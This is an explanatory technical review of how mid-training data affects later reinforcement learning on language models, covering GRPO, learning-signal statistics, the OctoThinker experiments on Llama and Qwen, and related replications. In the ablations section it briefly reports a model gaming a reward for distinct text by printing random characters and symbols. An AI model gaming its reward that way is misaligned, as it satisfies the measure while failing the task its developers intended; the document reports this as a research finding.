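# How mid-training choices affect later reinforcement learning on language models

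## What mid-training is and what it means for reinforcement learning to scale

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages, with mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL). In mid-training, the model continues learning to predict the next token, but on a smaller and more selective mix of mathematics, code, worked reasoning and instructions. In RL, the model generates answers, a scorer grades them, and each update makes the better answers more likely. The scorer can only grade answers that the model generates, so the choice of mid-training data may limit what RL can do.

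### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Pretraining uses most of the compute. Training on trillions of tokens, largely from the web, adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside the network) so that it assigns a higher probability to each next token. The result is a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably answer a question. A model that has had mid-training but no later training still counts as a base model.

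Post-training is everything that comes after mid-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses to prompts. Preference training uses comparisons in which a person or another model marks one response as better than another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict those judgements and then supplies the score for RL. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the comparisons directly, without a reward model. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer against a known solution or runs unit tests on it. Developers often run SFT, DPO and RL in that order. Some apply RL directly to the base model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, in which case pretraining and mid-training alone determine the starting point for RL.

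Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, collected the token budgets of several published models:

| Model | General pretraining | Middle stages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 30 trillion | 5 trillion richer in science, code and reasoning, then hundreds of billions of long-context tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 120 billion, all for longer context |
| SmolLM2 | 10 trillion | 1 trillion of higher quality, then 75 billion of long-context text |
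| Nemotron-4 | 8 trillion | 1 trillion |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 5 trillion | three runs of 50 billion each, with the resulting models averaged |

Mid-training therefore ranges from about 1% to about a sixth of the size of general pretraining. Post-training is smaller still, and developers usually count it in examples. UltraChat-200K, a set of conversations for fine-tuning, holds about half a billion tokens. In a typical RL experiment, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran 200 steps with 512 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. That makes 1.6 million responses and, at the limit of 16,384 tokens each, at most 27 billion tokens. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger run, R1-Zero's, which took 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, or 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute.

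Mo and colleagues justify adding a middle stage by pointing to diminishing returns. After trillions of web tokens, one more noisy page teaches the model little. Good mathematics and code are scarce, so they are better saved for the end of the run, where they have more effect, as developers lower the learning rate (the size of each weight update) and the model converges. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two reasons that concern post-training. Leaving mathematics and code entirely to post-training risks an abrupt change of data that damages general abilities. Including a little instruction data in mid-training, around 1% of the samples, also reduces the SFT that a model needs later and makes RL more effective.

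### One name for several practices

The term "mid-training" is recent. In *Blog post of April2024*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user quoted a company announcement about "domain-specific mid-training" for Harvey, a legal AI firm, and asked what the phrase meant. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) repeats a report that the term first appeared slightly later, in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. OpenAI's job advert *Research Scientist, Mid-training* described a team whose work includes activities "classically associated with both pre-training and post-training".

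The term "mid-training" has remained vague. Tu and colleagues note that phi-3.5's developers used it for adding multilingual and long-context data, Yi-Lightning's for a controlled shift in the data distribution, and OLMo 2's for learning-rate decay (annealing) combined with a better data mix. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, add a later use, preparing a model for RL with reasoning traces and instructions, and think that the usages have now converged in practice. The ambiguity still matters when reading results, because "mid-training helped" can mean that a lower learning rate, longer documents or different text helped, and an experiment that changes all of these together cannot separate their effects.

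*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) gives the most usable definition of mid-training. It defines mid-training as an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, that mixes specialised data with general pretraining data. Under this definition, continued pretraining, an older technique for adapting a model to one field, is the extreme case in which the mix contains no general data.

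### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Much of the research on RL for reasoning uses GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) needs a second network, typically about as large as the language model, to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO replaces that estimate with a comparison among several answers to the same question. One round goes like this:

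1. The model writes a group of G complete responses, or rollouts, to one prompt. DeepSeek used 64; 16 is now common.
2. A checker gives each rollout a reward, for instance 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and, in the original version, divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage: $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r)) / \text{std}(r)$.
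4. The update raises the probability of every token in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%.

Then the updated model generates new rollouts and the cycle repeats. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. All tokens in a rollout share its advantage, including those in a false start that the model later corrected. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *DRIFT* that GRPO does not identify which step made the solution work.

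### Why the starting model matters

If all 16 rollouts are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all 16 are right. Luo and colleagues write the chance of such a unanimous group, for a model that solves the prompt with probability p, as $(1-p)^n + p^n$. With 16 rollouts, the chance of a mixed group, and so of any learning signal, is

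$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - (1-p)^{16} - p^{16}.$$

| Pass rate p | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 15% |
| 0.05 | 56% |
| 0.5 | nearly 100% |
| 0.95 | 56% |

When a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, more than 98% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no correct answer and so provide no training signal. If mid-training raises the pass rate to one in twenty, the model still fails 95% of the time, but the prompt provides a signal about 35 times as often. Achieving the same improvement through sampling alone would take about 820 rollouts per group.

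The strength of the signal varies too. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that a prompt's influence on the model scales with the standard deviation of its group's rewards, which is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ when k of G answers are correct. In a group of 16, this is 0.24 with one correct answer and 0.5 with eight.

Two models with the same average accuracy can give GRPO very different amounts of signal. Suppose both score 10% on a training set. A model that solves a tenth of the problems every time and the rest never gives GRPO no signal, while for a model that solves every problem one time in ten, 81% of groups contain both correct and incorrect answers. Wang and colleagues changed the mid-training data of Llama models until RL worked on them roughly as well as on Qwen models, and this is one plausible reason why the benefits for RL often failed to show up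 in their base-model scores.

Hopeless prompts can be common. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) reports that plain GRPO solved only about 35% of the problems in one hard set within 16 attempts, and it calls prompts with almost no successes the "dead zone". *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. Adding this filter raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, from 42 to 50 points. But the filter doesn't help the model learn from the discarded problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that filtering with a fixed group size steers training towards problems of medium difficulty and away from those at the edge of the model's ability.

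The calculation treats p as fixed, but RL is meant to change it. In the DAPO runs, the share of prompts with perfect scores kept rising during training, so fewer of the easy prompts provided a learning signal. A correct answer also does not guarantee sound reasoning. Luo and colleagues saw models guess the right option on multiple-choice questions.

### Scaling as a curve with a ceiling

RL scales, in the sense that matters here, if performance keeps rising without collapse as developers spend more steps or compute on it. Khatri and colleagues made this measurable. They fitted the pass rate $R_C$ on held-out problems, after compute C, to an S-shaped curve:

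$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ the ceiling, $B$ the steepness of the curve, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. Some changes to the algorithm moved the ceiling. For example, computing the final layer at higher numerical precision raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other changes mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling.

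Khatri and colleagues fitted each curve to one model and one training set, so their work doesn't show how mid-training changes the curve. Mid-training could raise only the starting score, $R_0$, in which case RL alone might make up the difference. It could also speed the climb or raise the ceiling, $A$. Which of these it does matters a lot when deciding how to allocate compute, but short runs are poor at revealing it. Khatri and colleagues trained for 7,400 steps and found that methods that looked better with little compute could end up worse with more. An experiment that stops after a few hundred steps, while the score is still rising, does not establish the value of $A$.

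### Entropy, coverage and response length

A score alone does not explain why a run stalls, so researchers track other quantities alongside it. Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, averaged over the T tokens of a response y to a prompt x:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log \pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the probability of token v given the prompt and the text so far. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. Low entropy means that the 16 rollouts come out nearly identical, and identical rollouts are seldom a mixed group.

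RL tends to lower entropy by itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a loop in which rewarding successes concentrates probability on them, the model then explores less and finds fewer new successes, and the next updates reinforce an even narrower set. Clipping makes this worse because, with the usual 20% limit, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. DAPO uses a looser upper bound for this reason.

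Still, a model can learn during RL without losing entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured a model's entropy on 1,000 prompts before RL, then added a term to the objective that held it near that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, and ended higher than in the run where entropy collapsed. Across other benchmarks, they found mostly weak correlations between entropy and score, so entropy is more useful as a warning sign than as a target.

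Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of k attempts. If R(x) is the chance of solving problem x in a single attempt, pass@k is the average of $1-(1-R(x))^k$ over the benchmark. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and it can rise while pass@k at large k falls. For example, suppose a base model solves one problem on a two-problem test 50% of the time and the other 1% of the time. If RL raises the first to 95% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises from about 26% to 48%, but pass@1024 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern often, especially in mathematics. They also found that both measures can rise. On a planning task called BoxNet, RL on mathematics problems raised one model's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

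Response length is the number of tokens in a rollout. Wang and colleagues average it over correct answers only. A longer response can mean that the model has learned to check its work or that it is stuck in a loop, so length alone is ambiguous. Length limits also add noise. The DAPO developers found that penalising answers cut off at the limit could punish sound reasoning for running long. Excluding those answers from the update raised their score from 30 to 36.

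### Plasticity and over-specialisation

Plasticity is how readily a model learns something new from further training without losing what it had. To measure it, Liu and colleagues fine-tune a checkpoint on a new task, then record its loss (prediction error) on unseen examples of that task and, to see what it forgot, on held-out pretraining text. Comparing checkpoints after identical fine-tuning shows which was more plastic. The equivalent for RL is to run the same RL recipe from each checkpoint and compare the gains.

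A model is over-specialised when narrow training has improved it on the target domain but made it worse elsewhere or less able to learn from later training. In DeepSeek's early experiments, a small model trained on 400 billion tokens of code solved 25.0% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but only 12.2% after a further 150 billion tokens of mathematics alone. Mixing the code and mathematics in one stage gave 29.3%, though the model was somewhat worse at mathematics without tools. RL can also narrow a model, in ways that are hard to predict. Cheng and colleagues used it to train a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and on many tasks outside mathematics one model improved while the other got worse.

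### The cost of alignment

The cost of alignment is the data, training steps and compute a model needs to reach a set level of safe or preferred behaviour, plus any capability it loses on the way. To measure it properly, researchers must first fix that level, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers, then count the training needed to reach it and run the same capability tests before and after. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) comes close to itemising the compute. Its 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days of base training, including mid-training, and about 9 days of post-training. Those 9 days also included training for reasoning and coding, as well as repeated trial runs, so they don't measure the time needed for safety alone.

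Most evidence on mid-training and RL comes from rewards for mathematics and code, where a program can check whether an answer is right. We can't assume without argument that it applies to safety. A reward model gives graded scores, so exact ties are rarer than with right-or-wrong marking, and the table of mixed groups does not apply directly. But if a model complies with a harmful request in all 16 rollouts, RL still has no refusal to reinforce.

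## Changing Llama's mid-training data until reinforcement learning worked

In early 2025, several research groups tried to repeat DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a small scale by applying RL directly to a base model. Nearly all the successes used Qwen2.5, a model family from Alibaba, while Meta's Llama models of the same size barely improved. Wang and colleagues suspected that the training data explained the difference. They continued Llama's training on different data mixes, ran RL on each resulting model, and compared the results with Qwen's. They named the final models OctoThinker.

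### One RL recipe, two outcomes

The study began with two unmodified base models of 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both received the same GRPO training on about 8,000 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty. Each batch held 128 problems, with 16 rollouts of up to 4,096 tokens per problem. The study measured progress on GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500 and OlympiadBench (competition problems), and AMC23 (40 questions from an American contest).

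Qwen improved on both easy and hard problems, and its correct answers grew steadily longer. Llama gained little and got worse on GSM8K. Its responses quickly grew to the 4,096-token limit but contained almost no reasoning. A typical response began with a boxed final answer, then repeated the same text until it reached the limit.

GRPO can't easily correct this habit. A correct guess in the box earns full reward, and GRPO also credits the thousands of repeated tokens that follow. Reasoning that comes after the answer can't change it, so RL can only improve the model's guesses.

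The algorithm may also have encouraged the length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, so longer wrong answers are penalized less per token. With an advantage of −0.58, each token of a 400-token wrong answer receives a push of −0.00145, but at 4,000 tokens the push is ten times weaker. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops this division and the division by the standard deviation. On a Llama model that had received extra mathematics training, plain GRPO raised both accuracy and length, which looks like a model learning to reason at length, but Dr. GRPO largely removed the growth in length. Still, this bias can't explain the difference between the two families, because Qwen trained under the same algorithm and did not collapse.

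A likelier explanation is that Qwen had already been trained on the kind of data that Llama lacked. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models readily answer questions without a prompt template. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, averaged 38.2% on five benchmarks without a template, 26.5% with Qwen's own template and 0.0% with R1's. The researchers suspect that Alibaba trained these models on questions joined directly to their answers. This is a guess, because Alibaba has not published the data, but it suggests training Llama on similar material to see whether RL starts to work.

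### Which mathematics text

The first experiments each trained Llama-3.2-3B on another 20 billion tokens from a different data mix, using the same learning-rate schedule. Differences between the resulting models can therefore be attributed to the mix. Differences from the original Llama could also come from the additional training itself, since the original had none.

The choice of web text strongly affected how much the model gained from RL. Wang and colleagues compared FineMath-4plus, a set of mathematical web pages, with MegaMath-Web-Pro and a larger corpus of their own, MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max. Before RL, the three resulting models performed similarly, with the two MegaMath models slightly ahead. RL then improved the MegaMath models a great deal but the FineMath model only a little. After RL, the FineMath model also produced the same kind of output as the original Llama, giving a boxed answer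 at the start and then repeating the word "Solution" over and over.

They attribute the gap to data quality, but the corpora also differ in size and style. FineMath-4plus holds 9.6 billion tokens, so a 20-billion-token run goes through it twice, while MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max holds 73.8 billion and needs no repetition. To build MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct graded a sample of pages for their usefulness in studying mathematics, and a small classifier trained on those grades selected pages from the whole collection. The same Llama model then condensed and reorganised the selected text, and some of the benefit may come from the resulting tidier, more explanatory style.

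Liu, Chen and colleagues got a conflicting result with FineMath. They too saw minimal gains from RL on the original Llama-3.2-3B, but a version with continued training on FineMath learned much more from RL, as did one with further training on questions and answers from NuminaMath, a collection of competition problems. They used Dr. GRPO and a prompt that calls for reasoning before the answer. Wang and colleagues compared the web corpora using plain GRPO and a bare question-and-answer prompt, and only later found that the prompt affected stability. FineMath's poor results in that comparison may therefore be partly due to the RL set-up. The safer conclusion is that MegaMath left the model less dependent on a good set-up, since RL worked even with a prompt that let the FineMath model collapse.

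### Worked solutions and a little instruction data

The next mixes kept MegaMath-Web-Pro for 90% of the tokens and used questions with worked solutions for the rest. One mix had short solutions from MegaMath-QA, a synthetic set built from web documents. The other had long chains of thought from OpenR1-Math-220K, which were generated by DeepSeek-R1 and include checking, backtracking and repeated attempts.

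Neither addition improved the base model's scores much. After RL, adding the long traces gave a large advantage over web text alone, but adding the short solutions still gave none. The long-trace runs were unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and sharp jumps in response length. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the long-trace models could write 8,192 tokens per rollout during RL and the others only 4,096.

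Later experiments suggest that the usefulness of short solutions depends on where the questions come from. Starting from a more heavily trained Llama, Wang and colleagues ran 10-billion-token trials with three sets of questions and answers, each at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the mix. OpenMathInstruct-2 and MegaMath-QA both consist of short solutions, but OpenMathInstruct-2 prepared the model for RL better. Its problems derive from GSM8K and MATH, the same families as the RL problems and the benchmarks, so the difference came from how closely the mid-training questions resembled the later ones. A developer who knows which problems RL will use can choose mid-training data to match, but some of the measured gain then reflects familiarity with a particular style of problem.

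Raising the share of questions and answers in the mix improved the RL results up to about 30%. At 40%, most benchmarks showed diminishing returns, which Wang and colleagues attributed to repetitive data, and they settled on 30%.

Instruction data had a large effect for its size. In these trials, ordinary conversations and instruction-following examples made up 1% of the mix, or 200 million tokens. With short solutions in the mix, adding this data produced better RL results after about 200 steps and a smoother rise in response length. With long traces, accuracy improved after about 150 steps, but response length still grew uncontrollably and performance still fell later. A shorter RL run would have missed both the improvement with short solutions and the decline with long traces.

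### More tokens, with no sign of it in the base scores

To test how the amount of mid-training affects RL, Wang and colleagues trained Llama on MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max for 100 billion tokens and ran RL from the checkpoints at 20, 70 and 100 billion. Before RL, the checkpoints at 70 and 100 billion scored about the same, both well above the one at 20 billion. After RL, scores rose with each increase in mid-training. The last 30 billion tokens had prepared the model for RL in some way that the usual base-model tests did not detect.

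The later checkpoints may have given GRPO more mixed groups, but the experiment did not test this. All three checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate. If that run used the same peak and floor as the 20-billion-token experiments, the learning rate was about 91% of its peak at the first checkpoint, 29% at the second and 10% at the third. The later checkpoints had therefore been trained on more data and had also gone through more of the learning rate decay. Separating the two effects would require separate runs, each with its own complete decay.

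### Keeping long answers under control

Long traces were the most effective addition to the mix but also the main cause of collapse. Wang and colleagues kept them and made two changes to the RL stage.

The first change was to the prompt. The original prompt labelled the problem as a question and left the model to fill in the answer. On the web, the word "answer" often comes directly before a bare result, which may be why Llama began its responses with a boxed answer. The new prompt described a conversation in which an assistant thinks through the problem before replying, and it told the model to put its final answer in a box. With this prompt, response length rose gradually instead of in spikes, but accuracy still declined late in training.

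The other change was to the length limit. They set it at 2,048 tokens for the first 200 steps, 4,096 up to step 320, and 8,192 up to step 400, instead of allowing 8,192 from the start. With this schedule, training stayed stable, response length grew steadily and benchmark scores kept improving. A low limit probably works by discouraging rambling, since a model that is still rambling at token 2,048 has given no final answer and earns no reward. By the time the limit rises, RL has already reinforced solutions that reach an end.

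This is in some tension with DAPO, which excludes cut-off answers from the update. Both can be right, because a penalty for running out of space helps when most long answers are loops but hurts when they are real attempts. The OctoThinker schedule used the full 8,192-token limit for only its last 80 steps, so the experiment shows that raising the limit gradually delays the collapse beyond step 400, but not whether it prevents it.

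### When longer answers help

Responses can grow longer during RL as a model improves. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied RL to many open base models. One of them, DeepSeek-Math-7B, more than tripled its performance in 80 iterations as its responses grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200. The study also had unstable runs in which responses filled up with repetition until they reached the length limit, with no deeper reasoning.

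Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, tried to encourage only the useful kind of length. They begin with an argument for why RL struggles to find long solutions. If the chance of stopping is at least ε at every token, the chance of a response of length L is less than

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{L-1}.$$

With ε at 0.001, at most about 0.03% of responses would reach 8,000 tokens, so RL would rarely have a long solution to reinforce. This argument is sound for a model that tends to stop early. But ε can be extremely small, and then the bound rules out very little. When a model is stuck in a loop, its chance of stopping can be close to zero, and the original Llama reached its length limit without any encouragement to write longer responses.

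To check whether longer responses add new material or just repetition, they count the distinct ten-token sequences in each response. In ordinary RL on Qwen3-4B-Base, this count rose with response length (correlation above 0.96), but the share of sequences that were distinct fell. The longer responses therefore contained some new material, but also more repetition.

Their remedy adds two terms to the reward. The length term applies only to wrong answers. It sets a target somewhat above the original model's response length on the same problem and subtracts a little for each missing token, so a wrong answer 900 tokens short of the target loses 0.03. The repetition term subtracts a larger amount when the same ten-token sequence recurs too often, with the threshold at ten. As a useful side effect, 16 wrong answers in a group no longer have to receive the same reward, because some are closer to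 the target length than others. The algorithm rescales rewards within the group, so even small differences produce a full-sized update. That update pushes the model to write longer answers, but it carries no information about which answer was closer to correct.

They tested this on OctoThinker-3B, among other models, using GSPO, a relative of GRPO that applies clipping to whole responses instead of single tokens:

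| Benchmark | Before RL | After RL | After RL with the two length terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 23.4 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 9.0 | 23.1 | 28.1 |
| AMC | 10.4 | 28.2 | 30.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Average | 8.9 | 22.6 | 25.6 |

Ordinary RL supplied 13.7 points of the average gain, and the length terms added another 3.0. This is independent evidence that OctoThinker learns well from RL, because it comes from a separate group that used a different algorithm and different training problems. The absolute scores are modest, though. Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer and somewhat larger model, averaged 30.2 on the same benchmarks before any RL.

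The ablations are the best evidence on when longer responses are useful. With the length term alone, responses became extremely long and the share of distinct sequences fell sharply. With the repetition term alone, responses stayed short. Raising the target length by 100 or 500 tokens gave steady improvement, but raising it by 8,000 at once made the model loop. OctoThinker's staged limits seem to work for a similar reason, since the model has to learn to use a certain amount of space before it gets more. Directly rewarding the number of distinct sequences also failed, because the model learned to print random characters and irrelevant symbols.

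Extra length helps when the model uses it to try another approach or do a real check, but even the successful runs contained some padding. Doubling the weight of the repetition penalty from 0.3 to 0.6 shortened the responses and left accuracy nearly unchanged. However, a sample of 40 solutions to AIME problems showed slightly more branching and slightly longer chains of dependent steps after training with both terms.

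### The two-stage recipe

For the final models, Wang and colleagues combined these findings in a recipe they call stable-then-decay. In the stable stage, Llama trains on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. The mix is 72.5% MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max and 10% general web text. Most of the remainder is mathematical code, and synthetic questions and answers make up 5% of the mix. Because the learning rate is constant, a developer can start the final stage from any checkpoint without planning the schedule in advance.

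The decay stage takes another 20 billion tokens, during which the learning rate falls to a tenth of its value. They ran it three times from the same stable model, which gave three branches. Every branch had 55% mathematical web text, 10% instruction data and 5% general web text. Only the remaining 30% differed:

- The Long branch used long reasoning traces distilled from DeepSeek models.
- The Short branch used short solutions, mainly from OpenMathInstruct-2 and NuminaMath.
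- The Hybrid branch used 20% short solutions and 10% long traces.

Wang and colleagues saved the specialised material for the end because they expected the falling learning rate to strengthen the effect of whatever data the model sees at that point. Their experiments provide little evidence about whether the same decay makes a model harder to change later.

Before RL, the models had these average scores on the four main benchmarks:

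| Size | Original Llama | After stable stage | Long | Hybrid | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 3.3 | 15.3 | 16.1 | 21.1 | 21.6 |
| 3B | 10.6 | 21.7 | 23.5 | 27.3 | 25.5 |
| 8B | 21.1 | 28.9 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 33.3 |

Before RL, the Long branch had the lowest average score of the three at every size. After RL, the 3-billion-parameter Long model was the strongest of the three at that size, especially on hard problems, and did about as well as Qwen2.5-3B. A developer choosing among the 3-billion-parameter models by base score would therefore have discarded the best one. At 1 billion parameters, however, the Long branch was still slightly behind the others after RL. Perhaps a model that small can imitate the form of a long trace but makes too many errors to benefit from it.

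Mid-training turned a Llama model that RL could barely improve into one that learned about as well as Qwen. It took only 220 billion extra tokens, about 2.4% of the 9 trillion used in Llama's pretraining. The comparison with Qwen is approximate, because Wang and colleagues report their RL results as training curves without final scores.

The result is also narrow in scope. They built 8-billion-parameter base models but ran RL only on the two smaller sizes. Nearly all their tests are mathematical. The broadest is a set of science and technology questions from MMLU, on which the 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 38.6% to between 48% and 50%. That is encouraging, but these tests can't rule out over-specialisation, because they don't measure whether the mathematics training damaged the model's writing, its other languages or its response to safety training.

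The Long branch's data includes about 6 billion tokens of distilled traces, written by models that had learned to reason through large-scale RL or by copying a model that had. OctoThinker may therefore have started its RL with habits that DeepSeek had already trained into its own models. That matters a great deal to frontier developers, who have no stronger model to copy, but not to someone who wants a better small model. Wang and colleagues list a version without distillation as future work. Hugging Face hosts the checkpoints from the separate 20-billion-token experiments, so other groups can rerun the RL from each of them.

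### Reasoning habits as the missing ingredient

None of this explains what the added data changed inside Llama, but Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) had already proposed an answer in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained the same two 3-billion-parameter models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires little mathematical knowledge but a lot of search. After 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%, although both started with similarly low scores.

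They counted four habits in the models' responses: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any RL, Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama. Even the larger Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked, so size alone did not remove the difference. They proposed that Llama failed because these habits were too rare in its successful rollouts for RL to reinforce.

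To test this, they fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen habits. After this priming, Llama learned from RL at least as well as Qwen did. In control runs where the examples contained an empty chain of thought, or meaningless filler as long as the real reasoning, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% accuracy, so the improvement did not come from having more room to write. When every example displayed the right habits but ended in a wrong answer, Llama did as well as it had with correct examples.

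They then applied the intervention to pretraining data, in a small-scale version of OctoThinker. They searched OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, for documents that showed the four habits and for others that showed almost none. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both groups in the same question, thought and answer format, producing two sets of 8.3 million tokens each. After RL, Llama trained on the first set matched Qwen, while Llama trained on the second improved little. Because both sets had the same rewriter, format and size, neither Qwen's style nor extra mathematics can explain the difference.

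The set was about 2,400 times smaller than a single 20-billion-token OctoThinker run, but the tasks differ too much to conclude that the larger runs used more data than they needed. Countdown mostly requires a habit of searching, since it rewards trial and error with simple arithmetic. Competition mathematics also requires knowledge, because a habit of checking is of little use to a model that can't tell whether a step is valid. Liu, Chen and colleagues found self-reflection in nearly all the base models they tested, but more of it did not reliably go with higher accuracy in R1-Zero's responses.

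### A partial replication

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an independent repetition of the OctoThinker experiment. It studies RL with poor feedback: only 8 training problems, mostly wrong labels, or no labels, in which case the model's own majority answer is treated as correct.

In their initial comparison, they kept only problems that the model being trained solved between 1 and 15 times out of 16. Every problem therefore produced both correct and incorrect answers at the start, so the lack of signal from problems the model never solves could not explain Llama's trouble. Even so, Llama improved less on MATH500 than Qwen, although it learned the training problems faster. With 8 problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its maximum training reward by step 55 and had gained 10.8 points on MATH500 by then.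 Qwen2.5-1.5B, half its size, took 170 steps and gained 32.1 points.

Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, as judged by another language model that sorted them by meaning, so low diversity wasn't the reason either. Llama differed in that many of its correct answers did not follow from the reasoning above them. When Rahman and colleagues counted variety only among responses whose reasoning supported the answer, Llama's lead disappeared. This counts against using entropy alone to judge whether a model is ready for RL, because varied guesses raise entropy too. It also fits the OctoThinker study, where the original Llama gave its answer before any reasoning.

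For the repair, they trained Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematics from Nemotron-CC-Math, a corpus that Wang and colleagues had not used. They then fine-tuned both this model and the original on 43,500 problems, with either full reasoning traces or final solutions only. The gains after RL were as follows:

| Starting model | Fine-tuning | 8 problems | Majority vote | 70% wrong labels |
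|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | Solutions only | none | none | none |
| Original Llama | Reasoning traces | modest | modest | none |
| With 52B mathematics tokens | Solutions only | little or none | little or none | modest |
| With 52B mathematics tokens | Reasoning traces | largest | largest | largest |

The bottom row, from a different research group using different data, supports OctoThinker's central finding that Llama learns best from RL after training on both a large amount of mathematical text and examples of extended reasoning. Reasoning traces also raised the share of answers that followed from the work shown, which gives some support to the proposed mechanism. In the third row, mathematical text without reasoning examples helped little when correct labels were scarce or missing. Good web text alone had been enough for large RL gains in the OctoThinker experiments, but there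 the model had thousands of correctly labelled problems.

It is only a partial replication, because the reasoning traces came in a separate fine-tuning stage rather than in the mid-training mix. The traces were again distilled, so it is still unclear how to produce such habits without a stronger model.

Other experiments suggest that these remedies suit Llama because its pretraining included less reasoning-heavy text than Qwen's. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) added generated reasoning to mid-training text and followed it with supervised fine-tuning instead of RL. Llama-3 improved more than Qwen2.5, probably because of this difference in pretraining. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), any amount of mid-training by imitation lowered the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base, whether on raw text or on text with added reasoning. Adding a period of RL within mid-training raised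 the average to 36.6%, slightly above the original model's 35.7%.

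## Olmo 3 and reinforcement learning as a test of mid-training mixes

The OctoThinker experiments changed Llama's training data but relied on guesses about Qwen's. The Allen Institute for AI released the Olmo 3 models with the data for every training stage, the intermediate checkpoints and the code, so anyone can check what a model was trained on before RL, or change the data and rerun the stages.

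Ettinger and colleagues trained base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. They pretrained the smaller model on 5.9 trillion tokens and the larger on 5.5 trillion, mainly from web pages, academic PDFs and code. Mid-training added 100 billion tokens from a new collection, the Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix. A final stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens extended the context window (the amount of text the model can handle at once) from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. Two thirds of the text in that stage came from the mid-training mix, so it partly continued mid-training.

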